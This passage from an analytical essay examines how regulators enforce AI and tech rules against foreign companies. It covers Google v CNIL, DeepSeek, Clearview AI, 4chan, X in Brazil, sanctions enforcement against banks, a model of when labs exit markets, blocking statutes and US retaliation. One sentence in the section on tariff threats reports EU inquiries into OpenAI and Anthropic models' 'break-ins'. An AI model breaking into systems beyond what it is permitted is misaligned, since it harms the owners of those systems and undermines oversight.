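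The Court held that EU law did not require Google to remove the links worldwide. Many countries don't recognise this right, and they balance privacy and access to information differently. Google did have to remove the links from its versions for all EU countries, and to prevent or at least seriously discourage people in the EU from getting around the removal. France's highest administrative court cancelled the fine in 2020.

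But the Court of Justice held that EU law doesn't forbid worldwide orders, and that a national authority could make one after weighing the rights involved. Nine days later, in the Facebook Ireland case, it accepted that national courts could order a company to remove unlawful posts worldwide.

A lab could use *Google v CNIL* to argue that an Article 93 measure stops at the EU's borders unless the Act clearly provides otherwise. The Act's wording supports this argument because it refers to systemic risk "at Union level" and to making models available on the EU market. The Commission would have a better argument if the danger could cross borders. Hiding a search result from people in France protects a French person's privacy there even if people in Brazil can still see it, but blocking every French user of a model wouldn't stop a criminal in Brazil from using it to attack French hospitals.

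Even if the Commission won that argument, it could not send anyone to California to enforce the order. It would have to rely on the lab wanting to keep selling in Europe.

### DeepSeek in Italy and Germany

Some labs have no company in the EU to receive an order, so authorities may turn to the app stores run by Apple and Google, which both have large businesses in Europe to protect.

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek became famous for a cheap and capable chatbot. On 28 January Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, asked the company what personal data it collected and where it stored them. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January the Garante ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data immediately.

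The app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores on 29 January, a day before the order. The order therefore can't have caused the removal, though the Garante's questions may have. The removal stopped most new downloads, but people who already had the app could still use it, and the website remained accessible.

A later case is further evidence that DeepSeek kept its Italian users. In June 2025 Italy's competition authority began investigating whether DeepSeek adequately warned them that its answers could be false. DeepSeek cooperated this time, and the authority closed the case in January 2026 after the company promised clearer warnings. So the Garante's order had not ended the service in Italy, but a modest demand from another regulator led to a change.

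In May 2025 Berlin's data-protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, asked DeepSeek to stop unlawfully sending German users' data to China or withdraw its app from Germany. DeepSeek did neither, so on 27 June she reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the EU's Digital Services Act.

A store that receives such a report must review it promptly, but the report is not an order, and the store decides for itself whether to remove the app. It can, however, become liable for illegal content that it knows about and leaves up. Google said it was reviewing the report, but neither company is known to have removed the app as a result. A store may hesitate to remove a popular app on one authority's allegation, before any court has ruled.

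South Korea had better results with DeepSeek. In February 2025 the company suspended new downloads there after the data-protection authority raised concerns about its handling of personal data. The app returned in late April with a revised privacy policy. DeepSeek wanted to stay in the Korean app stores and could make the changes easily.

Removing an app from app stores does less to restrict the model itself. DeepSeek publishes its weights, so an Italian company can run the model on its own computers without the app or any contact with DeepSeek. The Garante's order did not cover that use. The Garante was mainly concerned about data going to China, and a company running the model this way would not send data there.

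Users can also get around a block that a lab fully enforces. When Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT in 2023, OpenAI itself blocked users in Italy. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared programmers in Italy with those in other European countries and found that the Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days, then recovered. They also found a significant rise in the use of tools for bypassing blocks, so the ban probably didn't keep determined users away for long.

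### One version for everyone or one for each market

These cases suggest that a home state can stop a closed model everywhere, while a market state can stop it only within its own borders, unless the lab prefers to offer one version to all its users. The June order strongly supports the claim about home states, but it is only one case, and it ended before a court could rule on it. Even a home state can't recall weights once they are published.

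If a lab prefers to offer a single version of its model everywhere, a European rule can change the product in Japan or Brazil. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the "Brussels effect" and argues that it is strongest when a company can't easily make a separate version for Europe. Labs have responded to pressure both by changing a model everywhere and by making separate versions.

| Pressure | The lab's response | Where it applied |
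|---|---|---|
| Italy's ban on ChatGPT, 2023 | OpenAI let users keep their chats out of training | Worldwide |
| The same ban | OpenAI added an age check | Italy |
| Uncertainty about EU data rules, 2024 | Meta withheld its Llama models that could process images | EU |
| Investigations of sexualised images made with Grok, January 2026 | X stopped Grok's account from editing photos of real people into revealing clothes | Worldwide |
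| The same investigations | X stopped Grok from generating pictures of real people in swimwear or underwear | Countries where such images are illegal |
| EU AI Act, 2026 | Anthropic added watermarks to its models' text | Worldwide |

Not all of the worldwide changes are proof of a Brussels effect. OpenAI announced its new training setting three days before ChatGPT returned to Italy, but did not give Italy as the reason, and business customers had wanted something similar. Several governments were pressing X at once, and Indonesia and Malaysia had temporarily blocked Grok, so X's change cannot be attributed to any single market state. Anthropic's watermark is better evidence, because the company linked it to the AI Act.

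OpenAI and X each made one change worldwide and another only in certain countries, so neither seems to prefer a single version in general. Cost is a more likely explanation for their choices. Suppose a European rule requires a filter that annoys users and would lose a lab $20 million a year in sales in Europe and another $80 million elsewhere. If a separate European version costs $30 million to run, the lab will keep two versions, because using the filter only in Europe costs $50 million in total and using it everywhere costs $100 million. If a separate version costs $90 million, the lab will save money by using the filter everywhere.

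Labs can usually separate users by country easily. They already refuse service in some countries, and they can estimate a customer's location from internet addresses, phone numbers and payment cards. Anthropic had to shut off all users in June because Lutnick's test was nationality rather than location. If he had asked it only to block users outside the United States, Americans could probably have kept access to both models.

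Having separate models for different countries is more expensive, because a lab would have to train, test and maintain each one. In August 2024, X agreed in an Irish court case not to train Grok on posts it had collected from Europeans that summer. Leaving those posts out for everyone was much simpler than training a second Grok for Europe.

A market state that wants to affect a lab's conduct worldwide therefore has a better chance if it regulates training or the security of the weights rather than what users see. But the changes this requires can be expensive, and a lab that can't confine them to one market may leave that market. The EU's market is large enough that most labs would not want to leave it. A smaller country making the same demand alone would be much more likely to lose the model.

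## Making a foreign lab pay a fine

A regulator will usually fine a lab that ignores its order. Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can fine a lab without proving that a model was unsafe. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, notes in The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that refusing an information request, giving misleading answers or blocking a model evaluation is enough. If the lab doesn't pay, the Commission has to find assets of the lab's that it can seize.

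### Why courts don't collect another country's fines

A private creditor can often enforce a court judgment in another country. If a French business wins €1 million in damages from a Californian lab, it can ask a Californian court to recognise the judgment, and the court will usually agree if the French proceedings were fair. But the court will generally refuse to enforce a €1 million fine imposed on the same lab by a French regulator.

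US Chief Justice John Marshall stated the rule in 1825: "the Courts of no country execute the penal laws of another". In *Huntington v. Attrill* (1892), the US Supreme Court explained that a law is penal in this sense if it punishes an offence against the public rather than compensating an injured person. California's statute on foreign judgments, like those of most US states, expressly excludes fines and penalties. English judges treat foreign fines and taxes in much the same way.

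Judges have mainly worried about sovereignty. Collecting a fine is an exercise of government power, and a foreign regulator that could collect one through a local court would get around the rule that keeps its inspectors out. A judge who enforced only the fines she thought reasonable would also have to pass judgment on another government's policies.

Governments can change the rule by treaty. Australia and New Zealand, for example, enforce some of each other's regulatory fines. The United States has no such treaty with the EU. A 2021 study for the European Data Protection Board warned that data-protection fines might be unenforceable abroad for this reason, according to *How A Shady US AI Company Dodged Fines and Defied Regulators* (2025), an investigation by the Greek newsroom Solomon. The study suggested agreements between regulators as a stopgap.

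A second ground for refusing is that American judges generally won't enforce a foreign judgment that violates the US Constitution. In 1995 a federal judge in Washington rejected a British libel judgment because it conflicted with the First Amendment. If a foreign regulator fined a lab over what its chatbot said, the lab could raise both objections. If the fine was for storing model weights insecurely, the lab could probably raise only the first, but that could be enough to block enforcement.

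So the force of a fine depends on what the regulator can seize on its own territory and what business it can later deny the company. Seizable property includes bank accounts, equipment, the parent's shares in a local subsidiary and money that local companies owe the parent. For example, if an American lab's Irish subsidiary sells its models, the subsidiary probably owes the lab money for them, and a creditor of the lab could ask an Irish court to order the subsidiary to pay the creditor instead. The Commission can enforce its fines through the courts of all 27 EU countries, so it can look for assets in any of them.

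### Clearview AI

Clearview AI is an American company that has collected tens of billions of photographs of faces from the internet. Police forces and security agencies pay to search them. European data-protection authorities concluded that this broke the GDPR, and five of them, including the UK's, have fined the company.

| Country | Fine | Date | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | €20 million | 2022 | Unpaid |
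| UK | £7.5 million | May 2022 | Still in the courts |
| Greece | €20 million | July 2022 | Unpaid |
| France | €20 million, then €5.2 million for ignoring the first decision | October 2022 and April 2023 | Unpaid |
| Netherlands | €30.5 million, with up to €5.1 million more for continued breaches | September 2024 | Unpaid |

EDPB's *Facial recognition* records the second French penalty, and The Paypers reports the additional Dutch one. These bring the EU fines to about €101 million. Solomon found in April 2025 that Clearview had paid nothing. That October, the privacy group noyb said the company still had not paid, according to The Star's *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025). Clearview did not contest the EU decisions. The Dutch fine is final because the company never objected to it, according to JURIST's *Netherlands data protection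 authority fines US AI company 30.5M euros* (2024).

Clearview has no office, assets or representative in the EU. No single authority was therefore in charge under the GDPR's one-stop shop, so each authority could fine the company, but none had anything to seize. A spokesperson for the Greek authority told Solomon that it could not even register the fine for collection because Clearview had no economic activity in Europe.

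Some authorities struggled even to deliver their decisions to Clearview AI. Greece sent its decision through its foreign ministry to its consulate in New York, which reported in September 2024 that "no representative showed up to receive it". Italy tried the same route and also got no answer. Its state lawyers recommended hiring an American law firm. By April 2025, a commissioner at the Italian authority was working with the US Federal Trade Commission to notify Clearview formally, according to Biometric Update's *Italian regulator holds out hopes to collect fine from Clearview AI* (2025). Even after formal notice, an American court could still refuse to enforce the fine.

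Clearview did appeal in Britain, and in 2023 a tribunal ruled that the Information Commissioner had no jurisdiction over the company because its customers were foreign bodies engaged in policing and national security. The Upper Tribunal reversed that ruling in October 2025 in *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc (Privacy International intervening)*. It held that the exemption for state activities covers only matters that EU member states have kept under their own control, so a private company does not qualify for it by selling to foreign governments.

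The lower tribunal had accepted that Clearview's work was within the GDPR's territorial reach, and the Upper Tribunal agreed, though for different reasons. The GDPR covers foreign companies whose processing is related to monitoring the behaviour of people in its territory. Automatically collecting and sorting data for later use can count as monitoring, even if no human is watching, and the GDPR can cover Clearview even when its customers do the monitoring.

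The case was due to return to the lower tribunal, which has yet to decide whether Clearview broke the law. But Clearview got permission to appeal, and the Court of Appeal heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*). It had not ruled by early December. The Commissioner has spent more than four years trying to establish that British law covers Clearview. If he wins, he will still have to collect the £7.5 million from a company in New York.

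By contrast, Reddit, which has an office in London, now has to pay in full a £14.47 million fine that the same British authority imposed for failing to protect children's data. Reddit withdrew its appeal in December 2026 (Wraight, 2026, *ICO's £14.47m fine on Reddit becomes final as appeal is withdrawn*).

Clearview may care more about the orders to delete data than about the fines. *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026) reports the company's argument that a deletion order could end its business. Its former chief executive has said that nobody can tell from a photograph whether a person is French, so the company can't delete only French faces. Compliance would therefore be very expensive, and Clearview says it has no EU customers to lose by refusing.

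The Dutch data protection authority has since warned Dutch organisations that they could face heavy penalties for using Clearview, and began investigating whether Clearview's directors were personally liable. In Austria, the privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against the company and its managers, who could face arrest if they travel to Europe. The threat of arrest would worry the executives of a frontier lab with offices in Dublin and London much more, but the EU AI Act has no criminal penalties for them.

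### 4chan and the other services Ofcom fined

The UK's communications regulator, Ofcom, has also had trouble collecting fines from 4chan, an American message board. In October 2025 it fined 4chan £20,000 for not answering its questions, and daily penalties later added £6,000. In March 2026 it fined 4chan another £520,000, including £450,000 for having no age checks to keep children away from pornography. 4chan refused to pay. When Ofcom repeated its demand in July, the company's lawyer, Preston Byrne, replied with an AI-generated hamster, according to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… spin your wheels*.

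4chan and another American forum, Kiwi Farms, had already sued Ofcom in Washington, arguing that its demands violated their constitutional rights. *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act* (Curcio, 2026) reports that Judge Rudolph Contreras dismissed the case on 15 September 2026. He held that Ofcom, as an arm of the British state, is immune from such lawsuits. The forums had tried to use American courts "as a sword against Ofcom rather than as a shield".

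4chan lost its lawsuit but has not paid Ofcom's fines. The judge did not decide whether Ofcom could collect them in the United States. However, *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case* (Byrne, 2026) quotes his remark that American courts "are not necessarily required to enforce foreign penal judgments", whether or not those judgments violate the Constitution. Byrne is hardly neutral, and the remark doesn't bind other judges, but it matches the older case law.

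Most of the other fined services haven't paid either. By 6 October, Ofcom had imposed 31 fines on 11 providers, totalling more than £7 million, according to *Online Safety Act* (Griffiths, 2026), a letter from Ofcom's head of online safety to a House of Lords committee. Two providers had paid a total of £135,000, less than 2% of the amount fined. Griffiths explains that collection is fairly simple when a company has British assets, because Ofcom can get a court judgment and send bailiffs. Otherwise, Ofcom may have to hire specialists abroad to find out who owns the company.

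Payment is a poor measure of whether the fines changed anything. One pornography provider brought in age checks as Ofcom (2026) fined it £730,000. *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a report by the political website Guido Fawkes that four of the fined sites have blocked British users and three have carried on unchanged. By Byrne's count, Ofcom has sent orders to about 200 American platforms and only four have refused, all of them his clients. Some of the others may have ignored Ofcom, but Byrne, a lawyer who wants to show that Ofcom is powerless, has no obvious reason to understate the number of refusals.

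Ofcom can also ask a court to cut off a site's British income or make internet providers block the site, but only while the site is breaking its safety duties. A site that blocks British users or introduces age checks can therefore leave its fine unpaid without risking either measure. Griffiths suggested that Parliament might close this gap.

These results probably understate Ofcom's power over a frontier lab. Ofcom started with small, mostly overseas services that posed particular risks, and Griffiths expects larger companies to pay more readily. A frontier lab usually has researchers in London, business customers, and apps in Apple's and Google's stores, while 4chan can reach Britain from American servers with no British staff.

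### Starlink's accounts and X in Brazil

Brazil collected fines from X shortly after the company closed its local office. In 2024 Justice Alexandre de Moraes of the Supreme Federal Court ordered X to block accounts that he accused of spreading disinformation and attacking democracy, and he fined the company when it refused. On 17 August X announced that it was closing its Brazilian office, because Moraes had threatened to arrest its legal representative.

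Moraes then froze the Brazilian bank accounts of Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. X and SpaceX were separate companies with different shareholders, but Elon Musk controlled both, and Moraes treated them as one economic group. On 30 August he ordered internet providers to block X throughout Brazil until it obeyed his orders, paid its fines and named a new representative. Anyone who used a virtual private network to get around the block risked a fine of 50,000 reais a day, or about $9,000.

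In mid-September Moraes had 18.35 million reais, about $3.3 million, transferred to the government. Roughly 11 million came from Starlink's bank accounts and the rest from X's. X remained blocked. It then named a representative, blocked the user accounts as ordered, and paid about another 10 million reais in fines, mostly for briefly evading the ban. Moraes let it return on 8 October.

Nearly two-thirds of the money came from the frozen bank accounts, and X paid the rest to get its Brazilian users back. X had around 20 million users in Brazil, and rivals such as Bluesky were signing them up during the ban. The ban was more effective than seizing money, which could never have made X name a representative or block user accounts.

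In 2024, SpaceX's lawyers objected that Starlink was paying for another company's conduct. That was a good argument then, but it would be weaker today because SpaceX now owns X. A country that fines xAI over Grok could now try to collect the money from Starlink if Starlink has paying customers there. It would still need a law that lets it collect one subsidiary's fine from another. It would also risk losing Starlink, which many people in remote areas depend on.

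### Banks that needed New York

American authorities have collected far larger sums from foreign banks by threatening their access to dollars. When a bank in Geneva pays a bank in Khartoum in dollars, the payment usually passes through accounts at banks in New York. A large international bank can hardly operate without this process, which is called dollar clearing.

In June 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas pleaded guilty to violating US sanctions and agreed to pay $8.97 billion. It had moved billions of dollars through New York for clients in Sudan, Iran and Cuba, and its staff had removed the clients' names from payment messages so that American banks wouldn't stop the payments. Much of this business was legal in France. President François Hollande complained to President Barack Obama that the penalty was disproportionate, but the bank paid it.

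The sum was more than BNP's entire profit for 2013. Refusing to pay would have been worse, because New York's financial regulator could have revoked the licence of the bank's branch there and ended its direct access to dollar clearing. As part of the settlement, the regulator suspended some of the bank's dollar clearing for a year, beginning in 2015. Ryngaert may be right to doubt that clearing dollars gives the United States jurisdiction over a foreign deal, but BNP could not have tested the point without risking its New York licence.

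Standard Chartered, a British bank, gave in even faster. On 6 August 2012 the New York regulator accused it of hiding about $250 billion of transactions with Iranian clients, and ordered it to explain at a hearing on 15 August why it should keep its state licence. The bank replied that less than $14 million of the transactions had broken the rules. Its shares fell by about 16% in a day. The day before the hearing, it agreed to pay $340 million and accept an outside monitor.

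A single US state made a foreign bank pay a fine without waiting for the federal agencies that were also investigating, and it never had to prove its figure of $250 billion. The state could revoke the bank's licence, which would have cost the bank far more than the fine, so the bank had little reason to argue about the amount.

Frontier labs don't need a licence of this kind in most countries. The nearest equivalent to dollar clearing is probably the supply of advanced chips, which the US government controls through export licences. It could use these controls to make a French or Chinese lab pay an American fine. European regulators have no comparable leverage over American labs, so they rely mainly on those labs wanting to keep access to the European market.

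### The exit calculation

A lab can be expected to stay in a market and comply as long as

*profit from the market > cost of complying + expected fines*

The relevant profit is the lab's revenue in the market minus the costs it would save by leaving, mainly the computing power used to serve users there. It would save almost nothing on research and training, because it would still need the model for its other customers. A lab that loses money overall can therefore still lose a lot by leaving. Expected fines are the amount of a possible fine multiplied by its probability, which is above zero even for a lab that tries to comply, because it may make a mistake.

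Suppose a lab has worldwide revenue of €40 billion and keeps 40% of its revenue in each market after avoidable costs. Complying with a new safety rule would cost it €300 million a year. If it doesn't comply, it estimates a 10% chance each year of a fine of 3% of its worldwide revenue, the EU AI Act's maximum for a lab of this size. That fine would be €1.2 billion, so the expected fine is €120 million a year.

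| | Large market | Small market |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the lab's revenue | 20% | 0.5% |
| Revenue | €8 billion | €200 million |
| Profit at a 40% margin | €3.2 billion | €80 million |
| Compliance and expected fines | €420 million | €420 million |
| Yearly result of staying | €2.78 billion gain | €340 million loss |
| Maximum fine compared with a year's profit | 38% | 1,500% |

The lab stays in the large market and leaves the small one. Staying and leaving are equally profitable when a market provides about 2.6% of the lab's revenue. The margin is an assumption, but the lab would stay in the large market even if the margin were as low as 6%.

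Losing the large market for a year would cost the lab €3.2 billion, nearly three times the maximum fine. The difference matters most when compliance is expensive. If compliance cost €1.5 billion a year and the lab expected the maximum fine every year for refusing, it would keep more by refusing (€2 billion) than by complying (€1.7 billion). If the regulator could also withdraw the model from the market, the lab would comply, because refusing would leave it with nothing from that market. The Commission has this power under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, and it is probably more useful than the power to fine.

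The maximum fine adds little in the small market. The country could never collect €1.2 billion from a lab that earns €80 million a year there and keeps few assets in the country, because the lab would leave first. In general, whatever the lab's size, a fine of 3% of worldwide turnover is more than a year's profit from a market whenever the market's share of revenue multiplied by the profit margin is below 3%. A regulator in a small country gains nothing by copying the EU's percentage. It can gain a lot by copying the EU's rules, because a lab that already complies with them for Europe might spend only €10 million to follow them in one more country and would have good reason to stay.

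All of this assumes that the fine is based on the whole group's turnover, which is uncertain under the AI Act. The calculation also leaves out the option of defying the regulator from abroad, as Clearview and 4chan did. A company loses almost nothing by doing so until somebody blocks it or seizes its property. 4chan has about 1.4 million British visitors a month out of more than 20 million worldwide, according to Katten Muchin Rosenman's *Dear Ofcom your case is legally void*, and it keeps them unless Ofcom gets it blocked. A lab that sells subscriptions would find it harder to defy a regulator, because it needs app stores, card companies and business customers, all of which have to obey local law.

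### Delays, withdrawals and threats to leave

Companies' behaviour mostly fits the calculation when it is done separately for each product. Meta told investors in 2022 that it would probably have to withdraw Facebook and Instagram from Europe if it lost the right to send Europeans' data to the United States. In May 2023 the Irish authority ordered it to stop the transfers and fined it €1.2 billion. Meta, which earned more than a fifth of its revenue in Europe, appealed and stayed. A new agreement between the EU and the United States solved most of the problem that July, so Meta never had to show whether it would have left.

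Companies withdraw more readily when a rule affects a product that earns them little. Google closed its news service in Spain in 2014 after a law required it to pay publishers, and reopened it in 2022 after the law changed. In Canada, Meta has blocked news on Facebook and Instagram since 2023 to avoid paying publishers under a similar law. Google objected to the same law but agreed to pay 100 million Canadian dollars a year, because news is worth more to a search engine than to a social network.

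A company that leaves a country can still be fined for what it did before leaving. The American image site Imgur blocked British users in September 2025, after the Information Commissioner's Office told the site's owner that it planned a fine. The office replied that leaving the UK would not protect a company from penalties for past breaches. That is legally correct, but the office would still have to collect the money.

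AI labs have delayed launches more often than they have left markets. Google opened its Bard chatbot to about 180 countries in May 2023 but kept it out of the EU until July, after the Irish authority complained that it had too little information about the chatbot. Anthropic brought its Claude app to the EU in May 2024, ten months after launching it in the United States and Britain. A delay costs a lab a few months of one product's European profit, and gives it time to prepare documents and see how regulators treat its rivals. Labs rarely explain these decisions, and some delays may have been due more to translation or a shortage of computing power.

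A lab can also try to get a better rule by threatening to leave. In May 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company might stop operating in Europe if it could not comply. Two days later he said that it had no plans to leave. His threat was never very credible by the exit calculation, because the European market is so large, but lawmakers could not see OpenAI's figures to check this.

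Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, draws on the history of competition policy, privacy law, intellectual property and cloud computing to examine how governments use regulation to promote their national interests, and how companies try to influence the rules or play one country off against another. Both then face a choice between two risks: separate national rules may subject companies to conflicting requirements and lead them to move their business to wherever the rules are weakest, while common rules require countries to give up some freedom to favour their own interests. Lancieri expects some countries with similar interests to form clubs, but expects their differences to push them back towards acting alone.

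A small market could change the result by joining a club of countries. If 20 countries, each with 0.5% of the lab's revenue, adopted the same safety rule and agreed to withdraw the lab's models together, the lab would have €1.6 billion a year at stake instead of €80 million. It would stay even if it still faced €420 million in compliance costs and expected fines. But each country would be tempted to let the lab remain on easier terms while the other 19 carried out the threat. Fear of US tariffs could add to that temptation, since President Trump threatened the EU with tariffs after the EU fined Google in July 2026.

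## When governments give conflicting orders or retaliate

The exit calculation assumes that a lab deals with one government at a time. A second government can change the result by making it illegal for the lab to obey the regulator, punishing the regulator's country for enforcing its rules, or holding the lab's people and property so that the lab cannot leave.

### Laws against obeying foreign orders

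A blocking statute forbids companies to obey certain foreign orders. France's 1968 statute bars anyone from giving commercial or technical information to foreign authorities as evidence, except through a treaty, and the penalties include up to six months in prison. China's Data Security Law of 2021 similarly forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign courts or police without permission.

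The U.S. Supreme Court decided how American judges should treat such laws in *Aérospatiale* (1987). A light aircraft had crashed in Iowa, and the injured people sued its makers, two companies owned by the French state. The companies argued that French law stopped them from handing over documents. The justices held that a blocking statute doesn't remove an American judge's power to demand evidence from a company in the case. The judge should instead weigh:

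- how important the documents are to the case
- how specific the request is
- whether the information originated in the United States
- whether there is another way to get it
- whether refusal would harm American interests more than disclosure would harm the other country's

Judges have since also considered the company's good faith and the hardship it would face, including its real risk of prosecution. They usually order the company to produce the documents, partly because France has hardly ever prosecuted anyone under its blocking statute. In the best-known conviction, upheld by France's highest court in 2007, a lawyer was fined €10,000. A government may therefore have to punish some companies for violating its blocking statute before the statute can protect others.

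Even a credible threat of punishment at home may not excuse a company from obeying a foreign order. In 2019 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld penalties of $50,000 a day against Chinese banks that had refused to hand over records in a North Korean sanctions investigation. The banks had argued that Chinese law required them to refuse.

The EU's blocking statute forbids European companies from complying with listed US sanctions, mainly on Iran and Cuba. After the United States restored its Iran sanctions in 2018, Telekom Deutschland, whose parent group earned about half its turnover in the United States, cancelled the phone and internet contracts of an Iranian bank's branch in Hamburg. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2021 that companies may not comply with the listed sanctions without the European Commission's permission. But it told national judges not to enforce the ban if the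 resulting losses would be disproportionate. So a European company with enough American business may be able to comply with the US sanctions anyway.

The EU could extend its list to cover American orders that cut off AI models, but this would do little for customers of Anthropic's Irish company. That company probably can't switch the models back on, so the EU would be penalising it for something it doesn't control.

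The United States can block a European order without a blocking statute. If the Commission had demanded access to Mythos 5 while the June 2026 directive barred foreigners from using it, Anthropic would have had to choose between a European fine and possible criminal charges against its executives in the United States, and it would almost certainly have obeyed the US government.

### Microsoft and the International Criminal Court

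In February 2025 President Trump authorised sanctions against officials of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, which had issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. The first target was the chief prosecutor, Karim Khan. American companies generally may not provide services to people under such sanctions. In May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email account and moved to a Swiss provider.

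Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, denied that the company had ever stopped or suspended services to the court. Microsoft also said it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to Khan's disconnection. These statements don't make clear who closed his account. The court might have closed it to protect the service for everyone else. In October 2025, the court decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source package.

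The EU had not added these sanctions to its blocking statute, so no European law clearly required Microsoft to keep serving Khan. A demand for data could create a more direct conflict. The CLOUD Act can require Microsoft to hand over data it controls in France, but under the GDPR a foreign order is not sufficient reason to send personal data abroad.

A French subsidiary can't promise to keep data from the US government when its American parent can access that data. In June 2025, a French Senate inquiry asked Anton Carniaux, the legal director of Microsoft's French subsidiary, whether he could guarantee under oath that French citizens' data would never go to the US government without French permission. He said he could not, though he added that this had never happened.

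Smith had promised that April to contest any order to suspend cloud services in Europe, in court if necessary. Microsoft also planned to store backup copies of its code in Switzerland and let European partners keep the services running if it lost in court. The promise to sue offers limited protection, because an order can take effect before a judge rules, as the June directive to Anthropic did. The Swiss backup could be more useful, but a European partner couldn't run a frontier model with it unless the lab had also stored the weights there.

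### The UK's order to Apple

The US government has also used its influence to protect an American company from a foreign order. In February 2025, newspapers reported that the UK had secretly ordered Apple to keep the ability to read customers' iCloud backups. The order was a technical capability notice, which requires a company to maintain the ability to help investigators. It conflicted with Apple's Advanced Data Protection, a feature that stores the encryption keys only on users' devices, so Apple can't read those backups even under a court order.

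The original notice seems to have reached well beyond Britain. According to a court filing described in Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor*, the notice would let Apple access the data of iCloud customers anywhere in the world. Apple withdrew Advanced Data Protection from the UK that February but kept offering it elsewhere.

American politicians of both parties objected to the order. Trump compared it to "something that you hear about with China", and Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, ordered a legal review (Martin, *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, 2026). Two members of Congress urged her to reconsider intelligence-sharing with Britain if it did not back down. In August 2025, Gabbard announced that Britain had dropped its demand for access to Americans' encrypted data (Reuters,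 *US spy chief Gabbard says UK agreed to drop 'backdoor' mandate*, 2025).

The UK government replaced the first notice with one covering only "British users", according to an October 2025 Financial Times report cited in Privacy International's *About our challenge against the UK's secret powers*. Privacy International, a campaign group that is challenging the powers in court, notes that the phrase could mean citizens, residents or anyone in the country. The tribunal dismissed Apple's first challenge that month because circumstances had changed, and Apple reportedly brought another in 2026.

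On 19 November 2026 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears cases about secret surveillance, confirmed that the UK government had given Apple a notice. The tribunal did not publish the notice's contents or decide whether it was lawful. A hearing on its lawfulness is due in the first half of 2027. Apple questions whether the government can use these powers to regulate the security features a company offers, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026). As of 21 November, new users in the UK still couldn't turn on Advanced Data Protection, while users in other countries could. Existing UK users of the feature will eventually need to turn it off, but Apple has not set a deadline.

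American pressure therefore probably narrowed the order from the whole world to Britain, though the notices are secret and most of the evidence is the timing. It did not restore the feature for British users. Martin suggests that Apple effectively complied by withdrawing it, while the British government says the notice only requires Apple to maintain an ability it already had. A country where a company does business can apparently get its way within its own market even when the company's home government objects, as long as the company can confine the change to that market.

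### Tariff threats

The United States has used trade threats against the EU's technology rules. The Next Web reports that in July 2026 the Commission fined Google about $1 billion under the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest online platforms, and that Trump responded by threatening "substantial" tariffs.

Such a threat can involve much more money than the fine that provoked it. EU countries exported about €530 billion of goods to the United States in 2024. An extra tariff of one percentage point on all of them would raise about €5 billion a year if trade stayed the same. American importers would bear part of that cost, but European exporters in industries unrelated to the dispute, such as cars and wine, would lose sales.

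Canada has already given way to this kind of pressure. In June 2025 Trump broke off trade talks over Canada's new tax on digital services, which would have fallen mainly on American companies. Canada dropped the tax two days later, just before the first payments were due.

The EU has more bargaining power than Canada. Its Anti-Coercion Instrument, in force since December 2023, lets it respond to economic pressure with tariffs or limits on foreign companies' access to its market. But a qualified majority of member states must first agree that another country is coercing the EU, and those that export a lot to the United States may hesitate.

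A tariff threat may make officials less willing to impose new fines on a company, though it does not cancel existing ones. The AI Office is probably more exposed to this pressure than many regulators, because it is part of the Commission, which also runs EU trade policy. National data-protection authorities are legally independent of their governments, so a trade ministry can't order them to drop a case.

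The July threat did not stop the AI Office from sending its first formal information requests in August, or from asking OpenAI and Anthropic about their models' break-ins in October. But answering questions is a small burden for a lab. A large fine or an order to withdraw a model would be a much better test of whether the threat had any effect.

The United States has also targeted individuals. In December 2025 it imposed entry bans on Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had promoted the EU's online platform rules, and on four campaigners against online hate and disinformation. Officials who expect to work or travel there later may consider the risk of a ban when they decide a case.

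### European reactions to the June directive

The directive against Anthropic showed Europeans that the United States could also withhold AI models, although it was not a punishment for European enforcement. *Dependence Day?* (2026), by the French AI and Digital Council, described the directive as the arrival of the "kill switch". The council, which advises the French government, cited two precedents. Adobe suspended its services in Venezuela in 2019 because of US sanctions, and Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court, lost access to American digital services after the United States sanctioned him in 2025.

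The council thinks a long, large-scale cut-off of ordinary services such as cloud storage is unlikely. It warns that putting data centres in France would not stop an American company from switching off its service, though the sites might give France some leverage in negotiations. Its proposals include favouring European suppliers in public purchasing, reserving computing power for European model developers and recruiting foreign researchers affected by US restrictions.

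Most of this would take years. The council admits that France has few places to work on frontier models apart from companies such as Mistral and AMI Labs. Hospitals and ministries could protect themselves sooner by keeping a model with published weights on their own computers, since the developer can't recall it. The model may be less capable than the best closed one, but it would keep essential services running.

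Such a fallback would also help regulators. A country whose hospitals and ministries depend on one American lab has good reason not to anger that lab or the US government. If the country could switch to another model within a week, it could enforce its rules with less fear of losing access.

### Arguments for and against shielding home companies

Opponents of Europe's far-reaching rules reasonably complain that the rules burden companies with little business there. Mayer Brown's *Legal Grounds for Challenging the Overreach of European Regulations on US-Based Companies* (2025) gives the example of a Texas company that sells a single French employer a tool for screening job applicants. The company could face documentation, monitoring and oversight duties under the EU AI Act because of that one sale. Complying with EU data rules may cost a start-up more than it could earn in Europe. European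 rules can also change products in the United States if a company finds it cheaper to offer one version everywhere, even though Americans did not elect the people who wrote the rules.

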